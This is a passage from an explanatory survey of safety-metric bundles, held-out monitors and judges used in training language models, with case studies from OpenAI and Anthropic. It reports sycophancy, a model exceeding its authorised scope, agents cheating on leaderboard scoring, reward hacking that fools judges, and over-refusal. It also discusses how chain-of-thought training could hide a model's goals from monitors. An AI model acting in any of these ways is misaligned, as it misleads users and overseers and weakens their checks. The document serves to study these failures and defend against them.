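Adding more judges doesn't reduce the rate of joint failure to zero if some cases defeat them all. Chen uses a model in which a share π of cases defeats every judge, and each judge fails independently on the rest with probability α. The chance that all m judges fail is

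π + (1 − π)α^m

If π is 5% and α is 10%, this chance is 6.0% with two judges and 5.0% with five, and it can't fall below 5%. A developer could not tell that this floor exists from the pairwise correlation alone, which is about 0.31 here.

Chen tested the idea on 67 language models attempting 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that matched the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two language models and became less accurate as their number grew. With only 17 joint failures, the size of the gap is uncertain. The language models were solving problems rather than judging answers, so the result for judges might differ.

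The statistical model assumes that each language model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and fails when the score is below a cut-off. Predicting joint failures therefore requires the correlation between hidden scores, which averaged 0.78, rather than the correlation between right-or-wrong results, which averaged 0.53. Using 0.53 by mistake would predict joint failure on 0.16% of problems, about one-thirtieth of the observed rate.

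The test format also affects how often models all fail the same question. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, 18 models all failed on 10 of them. With enough models, a lucky guess can hide that none of them knows the answer. The number of questions that every model failed without options ranged from 3 to 19, depending on how strictly a panel of model judges marked the answers.

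Chen therefore recommends counting joint failures directly. If such failures are rare, this requires many labelled cases. If at least one detector catches each of 300 representative bad answers, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such answers would get past all the detectors. Reducing that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 bad answers.

### Common causes and later optimisation

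Two judges can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data, or because some items are hard for any judge. Replacing one judge might help in the first situation but not in the second. Kohli tried to separate these causes by dividing items into three groups according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Differences between the groups explained only 7% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors, or 14% with ten groups instead of three. However, human disagreement measures difficulty for people, so this adjustment would miss any items that are easy for people but hard for every language model.

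*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that the failures of seven jailbreak defences were far from independent, but that an attacker using a fixed set of harmful requests produced similar agreement with no defence at all. The shared failures may therefore come from the requests and be weak evidence about whether the defences work in similar ways.

All these correlations also come from ordinary answers, and Wong and colleagues found that even judges held out of training lost accuracy. So a low error correlation before training is weak evidence that two judges will fail separately afterwards.

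Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores before training predict how a model behaves when its reward encourages misconduct. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their political views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully or sycophantically each model treated these users than the others.

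| Measured before training | Correlation in therapy chat | Correlation in personal advice | Correlation in political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Average of three jailbreak tests | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Discrim-Eval | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Model size | −0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Eshuijs and colleagues compared seven benchmark scores with how models behaved after training in three tasks. A negative correlation means that models with safer scores behaved better. Three of the 21 correlations were statistically significant, and about one would be significant by chance. The Sycophancy benchmark predicted behavior well in the personal advice task, where the model could earn reward by noticing that a user wanted approval. The jailbreak tests predicted almost nothing. Discrim-Eval had fairly strong correlations,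 but their direction changed from task to task.

Larger models behaved better in therapy chat and worse in the other two tasks. When the researchers changed the advice task's instructions to describe the chatbot as a therapist, larger models no longer behaved worse. A metric that correlates strongly with later misconduct in one training task may therefore not do so in others.

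## Developers' reports of decisions made on several metrics

Experiments usually examine one bundle of metrics and one kind of misconduct at a time, but developers have to act on everything they measure. A few have described what their metrics showed and what they decided. These reports can prove that a failure happens with real products. They can't show how often it happens, because developers choose which cases to publish and can't report failures they didn't notice. They also can't show what a different bundle would have caught, since nobody repeated the decision with other metrics. Most of the facts come from the developers, and outsiders have checked few of them.

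### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

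OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

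Suppose a candid answer earns 1 point more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 to the flattering answer's reward. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Testing each change separately would miss this, though OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch.

| Check before launch | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
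|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No problem reported | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Measured users' approval |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

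The measures in OpenAI's A/B test included thumbs ratings and users' preferences between two answers, which are much the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal used in training. If users tend to prefer agreement, both the reward and the A/B test scores rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. The A/B test was therefore a poor held-out metric, even though its users were new.

None of the offline tests and safety evaluations used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, so making them more accurate would not have helped. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Only the expert testers seem to have made different errors from the other metrics, and even they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

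OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' doubts alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. A rule that let any single check block a launch would have stopped the update. But OpenAI didn't report how often testers had similar doubts about harmless updates, so it is unknown how many of those the rule would also have blocked.

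Afterwards, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and introduce an optional trial phase for some launches. The sycophancy tests should help prevent a repeat of this failure, while hands-on testing is more likely to catch one that nobody anticipated. In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is still a measure of approval, but it may correct for answers that please people only briefly.

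OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If this was the only one of the five that failed, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be 0.5% to 72%.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for longer tasks with less human help, after it did poorly on particular alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

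Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect: it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Persistence can conflict with staying within scope, because a model that pushes past every obstacle will finish more tasks but also exceed its permissions more often. A separate pass mark for each property stops greater persistence from making up for worse behaviour on scope.

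The decision doesn't prove that OpenAI's process has improved since 2025, because in 2026 it had test results on specific kinds of misconduct, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had only a vague impression that something was wrong. The press accounts give no scores or pass marks, so it isn't clear how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the standard in advance. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI would look for the cause and keep refining the model, but a pass on the same tests after repeated revisions would be weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

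### Chains of thought that graders saw by accident

A held-out metric can also enter training without the developer noticing. In 2026, OpenAI reported that this had happened with the chain of thought, which developers read for signs of misconduct. Some *graders*, language models whose scores help set the reward, had access to the chains of thought of the models in training. OpenAI discovered this by running a system it had built to detect such training on past training runs.

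OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had three main pieces of evidence that the error did little damage:

- Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly.
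- A score for *monitorability*, meaning how well the reasoning reveals what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, various amounts of training on the reasoning failed to change properties such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models.

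Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the error would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for the checks to detect. For example, two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because of their instructions. The comparison could then easily miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

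Redwood Research also described a hypothetical case in which training hides rare evidence. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the answers that these graders see, and the graders mark down only those answers. The graders scored 1.5% of the training answers for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so 15 answers in a million would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, the affected answers would contain about 150 million tokens. That might be enough to teach the model not to mention the desire. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, so the monitorability score wouldn't change.

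All three pieces of evidence are therefore good at detecting broad changes in grading or reasoning but could miss the suppression of a rare statement. Their agreement is only weak evidence about that possibility, which Redwood Research tentatively put at 3%. OpenAI staff said they thought the example was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research suggested new experiments on such rare statements. It also asked for a more sensitive comparison of the graders, which would divide the average difference in reward by the reward's standard deviation.

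Even if such suppression occurred, the chain of thought might still help catch harmful actions, because the model might need to plan them in writing. But it would no longer give the developer reliable evidence about the model's goals.

Redwood Research added that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. In response to the review, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publishing.

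Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. A developer that says it keeps a metric out of training may therefore be training on it by accident, and an automatic check of the training data is stronger evidence than the developer's statement.

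Such a check can't detect indirect influence. Training on a model's answers can change its reasoning, as in the experiments on spillover. Developers also sometimes train new models on the output of older ones, which may pass on any damage. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

### Automated researchers that search by score

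Anthropic has also published a study in which AI agents deliberately optimise safety benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models for about 30 minutes per method and shared their scores on a leaderboard, so each result could guide the next attempt.

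The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has a geometric mean of 36%, compared with an ordinary mean of 50%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

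Chen and colleagues gave their other tests separate roles.

| Test | Role |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Guided the search; agents saw scores but no test questions |
| MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (mathematics), IFEval (following instructions) | Disqualified methods that clearly reduced ability |
| One held-out safety benchmark | Chose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit | Tested the chosen method |

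In a Petri audit, one language model invents a scenario and converses with the model being tested, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them. The operating system prevented the agents from reading the held-out data.

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This comparison is fair because Chen and colleagues had not yet used that benchmark to choose a method. The methods they then chose also did better under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. These are good checks, but some are more independent of the search than others. For example, the held-out test for power-seeking used new games from the same set of text adventures as the search, while the one for hallucination used a different dataset. The Petri results also depend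 on a single judge.

The study includes a direct test of whether optimising a bundle of metrics generalises better than optimising one. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the usual bundle, the method widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. Three further teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on benchmarks they hadn't optimised. In the main jailbreak search, which scored three benchmarks together, the top method improved results on the held-out benchmark. The comparison isn't exact because the single-benchmark teams had eight agents instead of five, but the results favour the bundle.

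Optimising for a single jailbreak benchmark also rewarded excessive refusal. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Some models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. A bundle of three jailbreak tests could have the same weakness, since refusing everything would improve all three scores. Only a metric that penalises refusing harmless requests would reveal this.

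Higher scores on the bundle didn't always mean safer behaviour under audit. Chen and colleagues took methods from four points on the leaderboard and audited them for two of the failures. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behaviour.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
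| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that small models trained briefly may have reached their limit, or that gains may just be slowing. Selection for favourable errors could also contribute, since the winners came from about 150 scored methods per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection inflates the winning scores in their comparison with 28 human researchers, who also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

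The tests of general ability show how pass marks can miss a consistent decline. Anthropic's summary of the study described the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". But in an appendix to the paper, instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each method still passed because the test had only 200 prompts and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in a thousand times. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that the reported methods preserve general capability. The August 2026 paper changed this to "largely preserves", which fits the figures better.

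Some agents tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, a deliberate use of the optimizer's curse. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the detected cheats became a reported method, although the monitor may have missed other cheating.

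### Searches guided by the audit itself

In further experiments, Chen and colleagues used Petri to guide the search instead of saving it for the final test. Twelve agents spent a week training the open model GLM-4-32B to improve on ten safety dimensions at once. Separate checks rejected methods that made the model incoherent, more aware of being tested, significantly worse on any dimension, or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

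The refusal check made the biggest difference, with 69 of the 73 rejected methods failing it. The highest-scoring method achieved 48.0 on the combined safety score but refused too often, and the best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the refusal check, the search would have selected a model that was safer on nine of the ten dimensions but less willing to help.

The winner barely passed the refusal rule, which rejected a method only if the lower confidence limit of its refusal score was above the untrained model's upper limit. Both limits were 1.024. The winner scored 1.047 and the untrained model 1.011, so the best estimate is that the model refuses slightly more than it did before training. Testing the winner on a new set of harmless requests would show whether it passed only because of measurement error.

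Anthropic also tried the approach on a much stronger model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent optimised for that audit, part of the 65% may reflect luck or errors in Petri's judgements. Chen and colleagues describe no held-out audit for this experiment, and they caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured.

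## How to build and maintain a bundle of safety metrics

No study has tested a complete procedure for building a bundle, but there is evidence for each of the following steps.

| Step | Main evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the failures to catch | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that optimisation sacrifices unmeasured attributes | Experts' time |
| 2. Score every candidate metric on labelled failures | Kohli's finding that judges from different companies share errors | Human labels |
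| 3. Choose metrics by their joint misses | Chen's proof that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all metrics fail | More false alarms |
| 4. Assign metrics to training, selection or a final check | OpenAI's sycophantic update, which passed a test much like its reward | A weaker training signal |
| 5. Choose the aggregation rule | Experiments with several reward models | Depends on the rule |
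| 6. Run a trial training to measure spillover | Loss of accuracy in the held-out judges that Wong and colleagues studied | Computing power |
| 7. Fix the search budget and log every use | The optimizer's curse and experiments on reused test sets | Fewer attempts |
| 8. Recalibrate, rotate and replace metrics | Detectors that models evade but don't degrade | New labels and new tests |

### Listing failures and labelling examples

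The list should describe failures precisely enough for a person to recognise them. "The model says it ran tests that it didn't run" is more useful than "dishonesty". Developers can draw failures from past incidents, earlier training runs and *red teams* (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends that anyone who proposes a metric also imagine how to game it, a practice it calls pre-gaming. For example, if a judge rewards admissions of uncertainty, a model might hedge every statement.

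Developers can also search transcripts for circumstances in which a model fails unusually often, but a wide search will find some patterns by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured this risk by shuffling a model's errors on the LongBench v2 benchmark so that no real pattern remained. With 100 meaningless decoy patterns for comparison, the search found at least one pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles. Checking the patterns on separate data reduced this to 8.4%. With 1,000 decoys, the rate was 9.8% without the check and 3.7% with it.

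One objection to building a bundle around labelled failures is that they include only the failures somebody has already noticed. Quality inspectors partly address this problem with the *capture–recapture* method, which *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses. Two inspectors search separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both have missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose two red teams find 40 and 30 kinds of failure, and 20 kinds appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60, and the teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both look for the same obvious failures, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low.

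People should label the examples used to test the metrics, because labels from the metrics themselves would hide the errors they share. Shihab, Akter and Sharma built six detectors of reward hacking for models that play games and control simulated robots (*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2025). Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes. For the other 13,091, the researchers recorded reward hacking whenever at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular, and calculated the detectors' accuracy only from the experts' labels.

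The developer also needs good answers from the setting where the metric will run. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, found that false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on the tool outputs that an AI agent reads. It recommends comparing how much detectors catch at the same low false-alarm rate, and calculating how many tasks the false alarms would block. If an agent reads 30 tool outputs per task and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it will interrupt 26% of harmless tasks.

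### Choosing metrics by their joint misses

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled failures and three candidate metrics, each set to the same false-alarm rate. Metric A catches 80 failures, B catches 78 and C catches 60. Of the 20 failures that A misses, B catches only 2, while C catches 14. The developer rejects an answer if any metric flags it.

| Bundle | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
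| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 78 | 22 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| A with B | 82 | 18 |
| A with C | 94 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 94 to 96 | 4 to 6 |

A developer who picked the two most accurate metrics would choose A and B and miss three times as many failures as with A and C. Adding B to A and C would catch at most two more failures, because B catches only two of the failures that A misses.

C's advantage over B is unlikely to be luck. Of the failures that A misses, C catches at least 12 that B doesn't, and B catches at most 2 that C doesn't. If B and C were equally good at catching failures that A misses, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. The 6% rate of joint misses is less certain, because with only 100 examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

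Different metrics may also raise different false alarms. If A and C each flag 2% of good answers and never the same ones, together they flag 4%. The developer should therefore check whether A alone, with its threshold lowered until it flags 4% of good answers, would catch as many failures as the pair does. If it would, C isn't worth including.

This example also shows how capture–recapture can fail. A and B catch 76 of the same failures, so the estimated total is 80 × 78 / 76, or 82. The developer would conclude that A and B had found all the failures, although they had missed 18. A and C catch 46 of the same failures, which gives an estimate of 104, close to the true 100.

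The labels on metrics are a poor guide to which ones fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on pairs of answers and found that the effective number of independent judges was 3.51. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Similarity made the problem worse in some cases. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

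Detectors of AI-written text are a useful comparison because researchers can run them on millions of pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million pages written by people. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. But on AI-written text, the misses of two detectors from the same developer had a correlation of 0.43 on one dataset and 0.56 on another. Independent false alarms don't guarantee independent misses, so anyone combining safety metrics has to measure how much their errors overlap on good and bad answers separately.

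Reading the cases that every metric gets wrong can suggest an easier fix than adding another metric. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about a pair of sentences, 51% of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. Clearer instructions about what counts as a contradiction might improve every judge.

### When training uncovers a new failure

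If training teaches the model a kind of failure that isn't among the 100 examples and that A, B and C all miss, the model still gets full reward when it fails that way. Training then makes the failure more common.

| New kind as a share of all failures | A with B catches | A with C catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 94% |
| 50% | 41% | 47% |
| 90% | 8% | 9% |

Choosing C instead of B hardly matters once the new failure becomes the main problem. The developer needs a metric D that catches it, even if D does badly on the original 100 examples. Manheim similarly argues that when schools measure only reading and arithmetic, adding even a crude measure of time spent in arts classes reduces the pressure to cut those classes.

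The same thing can happen without a new kind of failure. Training against A and C may increase the frequency of the six failures that both metrics already miss. Before training begins, the developer should therefore assume that training is likely to push the model toward these failures, and look for another metric that catches them.

Some methods try to identify such weaknesses in advance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits a judge by measuring how often it accepts various kinds of bad answer, then forecasts which of these loopholes a model will find during training. The forecasting score was higher for a loophole that the model found than for one it didn't about 99% of the time. In three cases, a simpler score also correctly predicted which loophole would win. TheLoopholes were forecast to emerge at steps 55, 61 and 66, and actually emerged at steps 60, 80 and 50. In another case,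 the simpler score was slightly higher for the wrong loophole. The audit can rank only loopholes that somebody thought to include, but it takes far fewer resources than training a model to find them.

An *evaluator stress test* checks for features that raise a score without improving the answer. Akter and colleagues proposed these tests in a 2026 revision of Shihab, Akter and Sharma's paper. Afrin and Shihab describe the method as making controlled changes to answers to separate a metric's response to exploitable features from its response to content. For example, a developer might add an apology to an answer without changing its meaning, and separately correct a factual error without changing the style. If the apology raises a judge's score by 2 points and the correction raises it by 0.5, training against that judge is likely to produce apologies.

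The developer can also run the test after training. Suppose the average score has risen by 2 points, but removing the apologies from the new answers lowers it by 1.6. Most of the improvement then came from wording. The detection rates in the 2025 version of the paper are for its six original detectors, so they are not evidence that stress tests work.

*RubricRobustness* takes the opposite approach and damages answers that an automatic grader has already scored. It reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts of the answer or adds irrelevant text. If a safety judge gives the same score after someone reverses a warning, it is probably responding to the presence of a warning rather than its content. These tests need no new human labels because the developer knows what changed, but they reveal only the sensitivities that the developer chose to test.

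### Assigning metrics to training, selection and a final check

A held-out metric has to catch failures that the training metric misses, since training removes the ones that the training metric catches. The useful figure is therefore the share of the training metric's misses that the held-out metric catches, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

| Used in training | Failures it misses | Held out | Share of those misses it catches |
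|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | B | 10% |
| A | 20 | C | 70% |
| C | 40 | A | 85% |

C is a much better check than B on a model trained against A. B is a poor one, even though it catches 78 of the 100 failures overall. The developer could also train against C and hold out A, which would catch more of the remaining failures. But training against C leaves twice as many failures unpenalised as training against A, so more trained models would misbehave and the developer would have to discard more. These figures depend on the assumption that training doesn't change the held-out metric's accuracy, which only a trial can confirm.

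Selection and the final check should use different metrics where possible. If the developer used C to choose the model, a third metric will give a fairer estimate of the model's quality than its C score, which selection has inflated. Broad methods, such as hands-on testing or human review of a random sample, suit the final check because they can reveal failures that nobody put on the list. The drawback of holding metrics back is that the model doesn't learn from them.

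### What each aggregation rule lets through

In the joint-miss example, each metric either flagged an answer or didn't. When metrics give scores instead, the developer must decide how much one low score should count. Suppose three metrics give good answers an average score of 0, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold for each rule for combining the scores so that the rule flags 5% of good answers. The next table compares the rules on several kinds of answer. The penalty for disagreement is half the variance of the three scores.

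| Kind of answer | Mean flags | Minimum, or equal pass marks, flags | Mean minus penalty flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, and all three metrics score it 2 lower | 97% | 84% | 91% |
| Bad, but only one metric reacts, scoring it 4 lower | 75% | 97% | 96% |
| Bad, with two metrics 2 lower and one fooled into scoring it 2 higher | 31% | 70% | 86% |
| Bad, but no metric reacts | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Good, but one metric wrongly scores it 4 lower | 75% | 97% | 96% |
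| Good, but one metric wrongly scores it 4 higher | under 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

The mean is best at catching failures that slightly lower every metric's score, but it lets through more failures that lower only one score, and it does badly when one metric overrates a bad answer. The minimum catches failures that lower only one score, but it also rejects almost every good answer that one metric badly underrates. A penalty for disagreement between metrics works best against bad answers that one metric overrates, but it rejects about a quarter of the good answers that one metric greatly overrates, even though all three scores are acceptable. No rule catches a failure that doesn't lower any of the scores.

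When a developer only accepts or rejects candidate answers, applying one pass mark to the lowest score is the same as applying it to every score. Setting a separate mark for each metric has two advantages. The developer can be strict about dangerous failures and lenient about style, and can adjust each mark for how noisy its metric is. Candidates also gain nothing by exceeding a pass mark, whereas ranking them by their lowest score keeps rewarding increases in that score.

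Manheim calls metrics with pass marks "limiting metrics" and expects them to reduce overoptimisation. But he warns that airlines can treat a regulator's limit on aircrew hours as a target and schedule crews as close to it as possible. Similarly, a model trained to reach a pass mark may end up just above it, where a small measurement error could let it pass without being safe enough. The developer can raise the mark to allow for that error, but will then reject more good models.

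A reasonable way to select a model is to set a separate pass mark for each serious failure, then rank the remaining candidates by the mean of their other scores. In training, a model can learn to fool one metric deliberately, so it is more attractive to use the minimum score or to penalize disagreement between metrics. The metrics must then be on the same scale and measure the same property. An honesty score and a style score, for example, may disagree only because an honest answer is badly written.

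### Running a trial

A trial run should use the metrics and aggregation rule planned for the real run, preferably on a smaller model. Before and after training, the developer labels samples of answers and measures how well each metric separates good answers from bad ones. A control run without any penalty shows how much accuracy the metrics would have lost anyway. One training run provides results for all the held-out metrics, so a developer with five metrics doesn't have to test every pair. But reward hacking varies so much between repeated runs that a single trial is weak evidence. Ten trials and ten controls would be a reasonable minimum.

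Aether Research's *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* suggests measuring how often a held-out metric would fail to catch a reward-hacking model at the end of training, which is more practical than measuring the average loss of accuracy. A metric that loses a little accuracy in every run may still catch all such models, while one that is usually unaffected may fail completely in one run out of ten.

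Reading the transcripts is also worthwhile. In one of Aether's runs, the model began claiming hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This fooled the weaker judges but made the stronger ones suspicious of honest answers too. A developer who had read the transcripts could have tested every metric by adding repeated praise to ordinary code.

Trials on a small model may not predict what a larger one will learn. They can rule out a held-out metric that fails even under these easier conditions, but a metric that passes still needs to be checked after the larger model is trained.

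### Limiting and recording use

Before the search starts, the developer should decide how many candidates to train, which scores people may see, and what result would end the search. The number of candidates has to include abandoned runs. A developer who stops fifteen runs because of poor scores and reports the best of the five finished models has selected from twenty candidates.

The log should record who saw a score, for which model, and what they decided afterwards. If a team checks a held-out detector three times in each of ten runs, that counts as 30 uses, even if the detector never contributes to a reward. An automatic check should also confirm that no held-out metric has entered the reward by mistake, as happened with chains of thought at OpenAI and Anthropic.

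Aether's researchers recommend a few checks during training but warn that frequent checks can turn into optimisation. The developer can reduce this risk by setting a stopping rule in advance and telling the team only whether the run may continue. This reveals much less than exact scores would, and Thresholdout and the Ladder limit feedback in a similar way. Limited feedback also makes problems harder to diagnose, so the developer may have to give up a metric as an independent check to find out what went wrong.

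If each round of candidates builds on the previous round's scores, the assumptions behind Afrin and Shihab's bounds may stop holding during the search. Labelling a fresh sample of answers from each round would test whether they still hold, but it makes long searches expensive.

### Secrecy, randomisation and choosing metrics afterwards

Manheim recommends several ways to make metrics harder to game.

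| Method | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Gaming one metric may lower another | The combined goal is harder to understand |
| Secrecy | People can't aim at a metric they don't know | Less trust, and the secret leaks over time |
| Randomisation | Gaming any one metric is less likely to pay | Rewards can seem arbitrary |
| Post-hoc choice | Nobody knows in advance which metrics will count | Delayed feedback, and room for favouritism |

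He was writing mainly about people, and not all of this carries over to training a model. Rewards give a model information about a metric even if nobody describes the metric to it. Secrecy therefore can't protect a metric used in training, but it can keep test questions out of the training data and stop a developer's staff from tuning the model to a held-out test.

Randomising the weights in a reward also has limited value. If a random half of the training steps reward only honesty and the other half reward only style, the average reward is the same as if every step weighted the two equally, so the model gets the same incentive with more noise.

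Randomisation is more useful for a final check. Suppose a developer has ten held-out tests and picks three at random after training. An unsafe model that passes four of the ten and fails the other six will pass all three chosen tests only about 3% of the time. The seven unused tests remain available for later models. But if only one of the ten can detect a particular failure, the draw has a 70% chance of omitting that test, so the developer should always include tests for the most serious failures.

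Choosing at random also avoids the danger that a company eager to release a model will decide, after seeing the results, that its best scores are the ones that matter. Manheim suggests fixing the random procedure beforehand and carrying it out at the end, or giving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved.

Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse these incentives in the 2026 preprint *Strategic Evaluation*, for cases where one organisation tests another's model. If the tester publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. If the tester draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by improving on everything it thinks the set might contain, which can include tasks the tester hasn't thought of. This incentive weakens as repeated tests reveal what the tester tends to ask. Testing on more tasks makes the score more stable but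 reveals more each time. Truong and colleagues conclude that the tester must keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the same kinds don't solve the problem. Their result depends on the developer having realistic beliefs about what matters in use.

### Hidden prompts and judges in AILuminate

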